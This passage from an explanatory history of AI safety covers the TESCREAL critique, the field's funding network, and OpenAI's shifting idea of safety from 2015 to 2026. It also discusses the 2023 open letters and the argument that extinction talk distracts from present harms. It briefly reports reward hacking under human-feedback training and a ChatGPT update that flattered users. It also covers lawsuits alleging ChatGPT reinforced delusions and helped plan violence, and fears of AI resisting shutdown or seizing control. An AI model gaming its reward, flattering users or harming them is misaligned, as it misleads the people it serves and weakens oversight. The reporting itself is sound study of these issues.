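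Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres broadened the criticism in a 2024 paper. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, the paper asked why so many companies had made artificial general intelligence their goal. Gebru and Torres attributed this to a group of overlapping ideologies they called TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists look forward to a future in which people's very different descendants live among the stars.

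Gebru and Torres traced these ideas to the eugenics of twentieth-century Britain and America. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leading eugenicist, and Ahmed points out that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers selecting embryos for particular traits. Gebru and Torres argued that the eugenicists' prejudices survive in the movement to build AGI, and that this movement harms marginalised groups, concentrates power and uses the language of safety to escape accountability.

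Gebru and Torres's best argument, which has little to do with eugenics, is that a system with "undefined" applications cannot be made safe, as Jaiswal (2025) puts it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper. An engineer can test a bridge or a heart monitor because someone has specified what it is for. Nobody can write such a specification for a machine that is meant to do everything, so Gebru and Torres wanted researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made nearly the same observation but concluded that people must learn to verify the machine's goals. Gebru and Torres concluded that people should not build it, which is at least as reasonable while nobody knows how to verify its goals.

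In November 2026, *Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro, tried to measure what the newer field leaves out (Silva 2026). Its argument comes from the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who wrote that Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he were all of humanity. If she is right, people may call a danger to everyone a catastrophe while calling serious and continuing harm to Black people mere "bias".

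Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. They said in advance which results would count against their claims. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook ethics papers. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Eleven per cent of safety papers directly mentioned harm to society, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

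Some of this gap comes from the definitions. The language model had to put each paper in only one category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination while the definition of safety did not. A paper about a chatbot's racism would therefore usually count as ethics, however its authors saw it. This problem affects two other findings less. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. Most AI companies also publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities that would make them add safeguards, but these frameworks don't require safeguards in response to discrimination, with Nvidia's and Cohere's named by Silva as exceptions. A company without such a requirement can therefore follow its framework fully while its model treats black applicants for housing unfairly.

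### What defenders say

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the label is useful up to a point. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it would cause deaths, yet both assume that the future will soon become very strange and that human minds are nothing special. Outsiders may miss how much the two agree on. But Brennan complains that Torres treats the seven beliefs as a single doctrine, when people who hold one often reject others. An effective altruist, for example, may fear AI without wanting to become posthuman or colonise space.

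Brennan also thinks the dispute is mostly about facts. Torres objects that longtermists care so much about trillions of possible future people that they may sacrifice those alive now. But if AI might kill everyone within thirty years, people can want to prevent that without caring about the distant future. And someone who thinks it won't has no reason to worry about AI more than climate change, however much future people matter. This argument is mostly right, though longtermism still affects how small a risk has to be before a donor ignores it.

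An idea's origins do not determine whether it is true. Karl Pearson, who helped found modern statistics, was a committed eugenicist, and researchers who measure racial bias in software rely on methods he developed. The origins of AI safety ideas cannot show whether a capable machine would resist being switched off, but they can help explain what the group holding those ideas fails to notice. The near-absence of race from safety papers suggests that this is worth asking about.

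The worry is also older than effective altruism. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that more capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer. Many people who now share the worry did not come to it through the movement. Geoffrey Hinton, who has called the danger more serious than bias and discrimination, spent decades building neural networks. Most respondents to the AI Impacts surveys were ordinary machine learning researchers, although AI Impacts had taken money from the network. Ahmed found that most of her interviewees were earnest and that some were neither effective altruists nor longtermists. In 2019 she met people who wore the movement's merchandise and told her they just liked the community.

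### The network in 2026

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that it wanted to help many more donors and had turned its programmes into funds that others could join. People had also confused the old name with OpenAI and with George Soros's Open Society Foundations. The organisation still funds effective altruist groups, and it claims to have "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety in 2015. That claim is fair with regard to money, but MIRI and others had been making the arguments for more than a decade.

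Coefficient Giving reported that donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million of the money it directed across all its causes in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, more than all the government money in the July table. Some groups now have several backers. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, raised over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn's fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

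Recruitment has also grown. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Students at the University of Pennsylvania have revived an effective altruism club focused mainly on AI, according to 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026). Some recruiters worry about what newcomers learn, and *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people can leave an event believing the conclusions even though the arguments confused them.

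The same few people keep appearing in different roles. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives the example of Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI and founded the research centre from which METR, a leading tester of AI models, later split off. He later became head of safety at the American government's AI standards centre, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought people mostly handled such ties in good faith. The greater danger may be that a funder, a researcher and the person who checks the research share a mistaken assumption.

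Outsiders seem to check too little of the work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent test of its main claim. The sample was very small, and one person did all the coding. David Krueger once asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish at the main machine learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

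But they disagree with one another. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* reports interviews with 17 specialists. Many of them thought the main threat was AI seizing control, but the interviewer found more dissent from the standard views than expected. Some of the sharpest criticism of the network also comes from within it. Transformer, which warned that the network's members may mistake groupthink for truth, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

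## What OpenAI has meant by safety, 2015–2026

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory co-chaired by Elon Musk and the investor Sam Altman, and received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017. The founders wrote in their 2015 announcement that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, copied the text the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the phrase a day later. The version now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015), still dated 11 December, has only "as possible", without the word "safely".

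Whoever changed the original wording may only have wanted to tidy it, since it was clumsy. But "safely" was the only form of the word "safety" in the announcement. It set a limit on how widely to share AI, which the founders explained only by saying that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly".

### The Charter's promise

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter with a section called "Long-term safety". Safety now concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race that left no time for precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. A typical trigger would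 be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

Few companies have promised to give up so much, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help. It also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because advocacy alone would not be enough. That belief would make it hard for OpenAI to conclude that a rival should win.

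OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, and it has never announced that it was ending competition with another project. Altman (2026) did not repeat the promise in *Our principles*. He wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI applied the idea of safety to an existing program, GPT-2. This language model had 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and OpenAI had trained it on text from eight million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue a prompt coherently for about a page, though it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version, because people might use the full one to produce fake news,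 impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research group was known to have given safety as a reason for secrecy before.

Many researchers thought the danger was overstated. Zachary Lipton, who edited the blog Approximately Correct, had believed that machine-written text posed some risk since 2015, when he trained networks to write fake product reviews. But he considered GPT-2 an ordinary step that any of dozens of laboratories might have taken within a month or two, so he saw no benefit in withholding it. He also objected to the publicity. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait.

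OpenAI had conceded that others could reproduce the model. It hoped to gain some time and, before the stakes were higher, to get researchers used to discussing what they should publish. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019.

When OpenAI released the full model, it also reported what it and its partners had learned. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That was weak evidence about the full model, which the public had not had until then, but no wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed its release either. Lipton was right about GPT-2, though his argument would not apply to a model that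 only one laboratory could build.

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* connected the company's caution over GPT-2 with an old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. OpenAI now expected gradual progress, and preferred to release each system and learn from its use. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, called this a rewriting of history. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) quotes him saying that none of the caution had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly, and that releasing GPT-2 in stages had itself been a gradual approach.

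The 2019 announcement supports Brundage, since it discusses spam and fake news but not a sudden leap to AGI. Brundage worried that OpenAI now required overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding anything back. Altman nevertheless wrote in 2026 that the fear about GPT-2 was "a misplaced worry".

### The founders of Anthropic

Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and Jack Clark, were among those who left in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic. OpenAI (2020) announced Dario Amodei's departure in friendly terms in December 2020. It said the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research, and quoted him telling colleagues that they all shared "the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence".

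Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal* later interviewed people at both companies, and To Vima reprinted their account. It describes real disagreements about safety. In 2017 Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, and Amodei thought this close to treason. The account also describes many quarrels about credit and authority. Amodei was angry when Brockman and Altman left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama, and he fought to keep Brockman off the language models. When Altman asked him to stay in 2020, he demanded to report directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman.

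In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, from "public good" companies, which study AI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the best mixture was three-quarters public good. The memo shows that he had a principled objection before he left, but his terms for staying suggest that power also mattered to him.

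Neither man has since said much to settle it. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2026 that "my vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Amodei told an interviewer that June that success in the market and with the public would "speak louder than any drama", Business Today (2026) reported. By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is hard to reconcile with three-quarters public good. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, Amodei admits that his company struggles to balance safety with profit, though it delayed training its next model in November 2026.

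### Training from human feedback

Before the split, researchers at OpenAI had developed a method that changed what engineers meant by a safe model. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. Nobody could easily write a formula for a good backflip, so a person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, about 900 times. OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the result, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It works in three steps:

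1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors write good answers to a range of requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. **Comparisons.** The model gives several answers to the same request, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such rankings to give each answer a score.
3. **Practice.** The first model answers new requests, the reward model scores its answers, and the training software adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

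In the second step, the engineers treat the difference between two scores as a prediction of which answer a person would prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

r(A) and r(B) are the scores. If they are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 per cent, and if A scores one point higher, it is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. In the third step, the engineers subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts too far from the one that imitated the demonstrations. Without this penalty, the model tends to give odd answers that the reward model overrates, the kind of reward hacking Amodei had described with his cleaning robot.

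A contractor might prefer one answer because it follows the instruction, another because it contains no slur, and a third because it refuses to help someone poison a person. The first preference concerns alignment in Christiano's sense, the second concerns the bias that fairness researchers studied, and the third concerns preventing misuse. The reward model turns all three into a single score. The same engineers could now work on all of them with the same tools, and it became natural to call all three "safety". In its 2025 post, OpenAI lists both "core safety values" and following users' instructions as parts of training a model for safety.

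These aims can conflict, as the InstructGPT results show. InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent less toxic output than GPT-3 when researchers asked for respectful text, but much more when they asked for toxic text. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of gender and racial bias. OpenAI had told the contractors who ranked answers for training to put helpfulness first, so the model had mostly become better at following instructions, and it needed further training to make it refuse.

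The method also rewards whatever people like, including flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had praised users' bad ideas. OpenAI said one cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The flattery was a mild form of the problem Yudkowsky had raised with Steinhardt in 2013, and it could arise without the model planning to deceive anyone.

### Superalignment and Altman's removal

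Training from human feedback works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on systems too capable for people to judge, a harder case of the scalable oversight problem from 2016. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led it. They gave themselves four years to solve the problem, and OpenAI promised them 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. By that year "alignment" covered so much ordinary product work that the word no longer identified the original concern. One member called Superalignment the "notkilleveryoneism" team, according to Shapira in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

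In one of the team's experiments, a model about as capable as GPT-2 stood in for the human supervisor. The researchers trained GPT-4 on examples that this model had labelled, with many mistakes. GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor, at roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, but worse than it could have with correct labels. This was encouraging, although a weak model's mistakes may differ from those people would make when supervising a superintelligence.

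On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Its statement did not mention safety. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

Many people assumed the directors had discovered something dangerous. Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a powerful new system called Q*, but a source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for three days, said the board had not acted because of any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm later reviewed the board's decision for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm attributed the decision to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace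 of development as causes. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

The better evidence that safety played a part in Altman's dismissal concerns his honesty. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said in May 2024 that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. In 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of *The New Yorker* reported on memos that Sutskever had helped compile. According to The Trichordist's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, the memos alleged a pattern of misleading statements, particularly about safety and governance. Safety was therefore one of the subjects on which directors thought Altman had misled them, but no public document shows that they dismissed him because they thought a particular model was dangerous.

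Sutskever and Leike left within hours of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team less than a year into its planned four years. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Nolan recounts that half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Fortune it had never received the computing power it was promised. By August, around half of the staff who worked on long-term safety had left. Fortune (2024) also reported that OpenAI had given its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch. In October, OpenAI disbanded Brundage's AGI readiness team and he resigned. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he said, when asked, that OpenAI was not ready for the system it was trying to build.

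### The mission without "safely"

American non-profits describe their mission in an annual tax filing. OpenAI's filing for 2023 described its aim as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found that OpenAI had shortened the 2024 version to one sentence, which says it will ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the removal of "safely" to the company's restructuring as a for-profit business.

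The change is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI had already stated its mission in almost the same words, without "safely", in its 2018 Charter. But in the Charter's next sentence OpenAI promised to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", and the filing has no such sentence.

OpenAI's working definition of safety had become very broad. Its 2025 post called safety "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". These included scams, censorship, models that undermine human control, inequality, and dictatorships pulling ahead of democracies. A month later the company narrowed the list of dangers it would test for before a release. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, and would rely on its terms of use and on monitoring instead. OpenAI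 had held back GPT-2, a far weaker model, because of the danger of disinformation.

In October 2026, the company also revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that, within limits OpenAI sets, a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of it. This is close to Christiano's idea of an AI that tries to do what its user wants, and the Model Spec treats preventing harm as a separate value.

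### The charge of safetywashing

Critics accuse AI companies of "safetywashing", a word modelled, like "ethics washing", on "greenwashing". It usually means winning trust by talking about safety without doing the safety work. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues used it more narrowly to mean presenting improvements in a model's general ability as progress on safety.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* called it "a false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately. Training from human feedback supports this view, since it made models both better behaved and far more useful. But a company that thinks this way can count almost any improvement to its product as safety work. OpenAI can count the product's release too, because it holds that people learn to make AI safe by using it. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Nolan that learning through release works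 best when each new model differs only slightly from the last, and he doubted that OpenAI's would. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought the 2025 post felt like "marketing".

OpenAI's record suggests that safety was not always just a slogan. The company held GPT-2 back even though this somewhat hurt its standing among researchers, and it followed its release plan to the end even after other groups had published larger models. Its safety staff produced methods that the whole industry now uses. The strongest evidence against the company is its promise to Superalignment, because OpenAI chose the 20 per cent figure itself and, by its own employees' account, did not deliver it. The promise may have been cynical from the start, or it may have been sincere but set aside when ChatGPT's customers needed the same computers, as Leike's complaint about "shiny products" suggests.

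### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped some users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June, and dozens of private suits were already under way.

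The states rely on consumer protection law, so they argue in part that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it knew of risks it had not properly disclosed. A court can test this version of the safetywashing charge against internal documents. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. It said it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

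The suits are mostly about harm to people using a product today, but they also raise older fears about AI. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) describes a complaint about AI that breaks into computers. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that some of the states want the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI would find that hard to do, because it wrote in 2025 that it had "yet to fully understand" how capabilities, safety and alignment are related, or how to measure the relationship.

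## The open letters of 2023 and the dispute over distraction

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Over the next eleven weeks, three groups published short texts about the direction of AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected to most of the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence about extinction, on 30 May. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the signatories as a "historic coalition".

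| | Pause letter | The reply | Statement on AI Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 27,565 by 5 May, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk | The four co-authors of "Stochastic Parrots" | More than 350, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Harms | Propaganda, lost jobs, machines that replace people, loss of control | Exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media, power in few hands | Extinction |
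| Blame | Laboratories racing to build machines nobody can control | Companies that build and release the systems | None |
| Remedy | A pause, then audits and regulation | Transparency laws, and companies that answer for their products | "A global priority" |

Many people who had argued about superintelligence for years signed the pause letter, including Jaan Tallinn, Steve Omohundro and Nate Soares of MIRI. Outsiders such as the economist Daron Acemoglu also signed. Some signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, and the institute then began to verify new signatories, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

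The institute's 2015 letter had been acceptable to nearly everyone because it asked for so little. The 2023 letter made a demand that companies could either meet or refuse. It called for laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce, and for governments to impose the pause if companies would not stop. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on machine-made media and liability for harm. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) added that the pause would not apply to all AI research or to products already on sale.

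Margaret Mitchell complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", the threshold in the demand. The institute's FAQs referred to models "larger" than GPT-4, but OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so another company could not have known whether its own model was larger.

The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", which Mitchell had co-written, as evidence of AI's risks, in the same list as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In their reply, she and her co-authors welcomed the letter's call for watermarks, which they had proposed themselves in 2021, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such ideas. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing, including harm to artists whose work companies had taken and to workers with post-traumatic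 stress from filtering what the models produced. They wanted these people to have a say, and companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models.

"None" was too strong, since the institute had asked about propaganda and lost jobs. But it treated both as things that might happen, and it left out the artists and the people who did the filtering.

Gebru and colleagues also disliked the phrase "powerful digital minds", because it makes the machine sound responsible. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. The institute blamed the builders too. It criticized laboratories for an "out-of-control race" and wrote that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI development, a line the four co-authors quoted with approval. Builders can be responsible for a dangerous system even if it acts on its own, and the two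 groups disagreed about whether AI posed that kind of danger.

The May statement gave people much less to object to. Its one sentence listed "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as something the world should work to reduce. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, which explained that people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). IT Brew (2023) noted that LeCun, by then head of AI research at Meta, did not. Like the 2015 letter, the statement left its signatories free to disagree about what to do. However, it focused on extinction, which the 2015 letter had not mentioned, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed it.

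### The distraction argument

Kate Crawford called the fear of superintelligence a distraction in 2016, and many more people did so after the two letters. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price (2024) quotes and attacks this line in *Big bang, low bar*. The House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, though one of its committees would not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

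According to the distraction argument, newspapers have only so much space, donors only so much money and parliaments only so much time, so whatever goes to extinction risk is not available for dealing with biased software or underpaid data work. On this view, people suffer now because of a danger that may never arrive. The argument holds only if the total attention, money and time for AI stays roughly fixed, and if what goes to extinction risk would otherwise have gone to present harms rather than to subjects unrelated to AI.

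Häggström (2024) pointed out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that talk of extinction could also draw more attention to present harms. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories a month about AI, all on present harms. If it gives four of them to extinction, only six are left for present harms. But if fear of extinction persuades the editor that AI matters and she starts running twenty stories, twelve of them on present harms, then present harms get more coverage than before.

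Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the pause letter and mostly sympathizes with the AI safety side, expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet. He found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the AI ethics side. One simple explanation, which reflects badly on neither side, is that AI safety had more press coverage and richer donors in the spring of 2023, and people who get more of the attention and money seldom complain about how they are divided.

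The opposite worry is that a society that attends only to present harms will be unprepared for worse ones. If learning to control a very capable machine takes years of research, that work must begin years before the method is needed. Huw Price, who co-founded the Cambridge centre on existential risk and also signed the pause letter, argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example was the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in 1986, engineers warned that the cold could make the seals on its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them and seven people died. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggested a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which he put at about one serious accident in ten million flights.

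A rule like this could seem to forbid anything that somebody can imagine causing a big enough catastrophe. Price replied that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, which is true in surveys of AI researchers. His argument works well against an editorial's call to stop talking. It is less useful for setting a budget, because it is about when people may ignore a risk, not how much they should spend on it. Some spending also serves both purposes, since a regulator that can already make a company disclose its training data, as Gebru and colleagues wanted, is better placed to inspect a more dangerous model later.

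### Three survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

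Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Everyone rated all three only in the third experiment.

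If extinction crowds out other worries, people who had just read about catastrophe should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. These are the differences between the two groups:

| Rating of present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
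| Impact (scale of 1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Some differences will appear by chance in this many comparisons, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. After that, only the +0.18 was clearly more than chance, and it goes against the distraction argument. The only result that fits the argument, the −0.42, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger third experiment did not repeat it. The headlines did raise people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but people in every group still thought present harms more likely.

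This is good evidence against the crude version of the argument, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. It doesn't test the more careful version. The argument is about having to choose between dangers, but participants could rate every danger highly. They had also read five headlines a few minutes earlier, which is not much like months of news coverage. And they were members of the public, who do not draft laws or award grants.

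### Laws and grants

The evidence on legislation is thinner, but most of it also counts against the claim that extreme risks distracted lawmakers from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most capable models. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes and workers' rights. The European Union's draft law mainly covered present uses of AI such as hiring, and the final version kept those rules and added duties for the most powerful general models. The best evidence for the distraction claim is Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which concentrated on extreme risks. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which was a setback for both sides of the dispute.

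Funding for work on AI's present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to Gebru's institute, in each case more per year than it had given before. In November ten American foundations promised over $200 million for such work. Most of these donors did not pay for research on extinction. Dustin Moskovitz would probably have given his AI safety money to work on pandemics or malaria otherwise, so the two fields were hardly competing for the same money.

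AI safety and AI ethics draw on the same supply of young researchers. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers overtook ethics papers between 2020 and 2025. Safety may have attracted people who would otherwise have studied fairness, or it may equally have attracted people who would have studied something else. A count of papers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Häggström cited two early attempts to measure the effect. In one, various indicators of attention and funding for AI ethics rose over the rest of 2023. In the other, a small experiment, people who had first thought about AI safety gave more support to solving ethical problems. He considered neither conclusive. ChatGPT had raised public interest in everything to do with AI that year, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the letters. Still, those who call the letters a distraction have not identified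 a law or a grant that they lost because of the letters.

### What the executives had to gain

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were selling the technology they warned about, and critics suspected that they hoped to profit from the warning. Price quotes *Nature*'s editors, who wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

Other critics feared regulatory capture, meaning that the companies wanted regulation of a kind that suited them. Two weeks before the statement appeared, Altman had told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. A rich company can afford a licence application far more easily than a small rival can. The two charges can both be true if a company wants strict rules for machines that nobody has built yet and few rules for its present products.

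The pause letter attracted the opposite suspicion, that it would help OpenAI's competitors. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued that a halt would mainly give other companies time to catch up with OpenAI, which was thought to have the most powerful model. Musk had left OpenAI on bad terms. PC Gamer reported that his foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million. In July 2023, a few months after signing the letter, he announced his own AI company.

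Self-interest explains some signatures much better than others. Hinton had left Google at the beginning of May to warn about the danger, and Bengio was a university professor. Amodei had questioned Yudkowsky about the danger in 2013, the year before he went to work in AI. The statement asked for no particular law, which made it a poor way to lobby for one but also meant that the executives gave up almost nothing by signing it.

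*Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas) points out that companies can use warnings about uncontrollable AI for financial gain whether or not the warnings are true. The executives' motives therefore cannot settle how dangerous AI is, but they matter when judging the rules that executives propose. What companies do when a rule would bind them is better evidence of those motives than a signature. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes, while Musk supported it. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that by September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk were all at odds with President Trump, who was resisting calls for more government oversight. OpenAI's position in 2024 suggests that its support for regulation had limits,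 but it does not show that Altman disbelieved the sentence he had signed.

### From a pause to a ban

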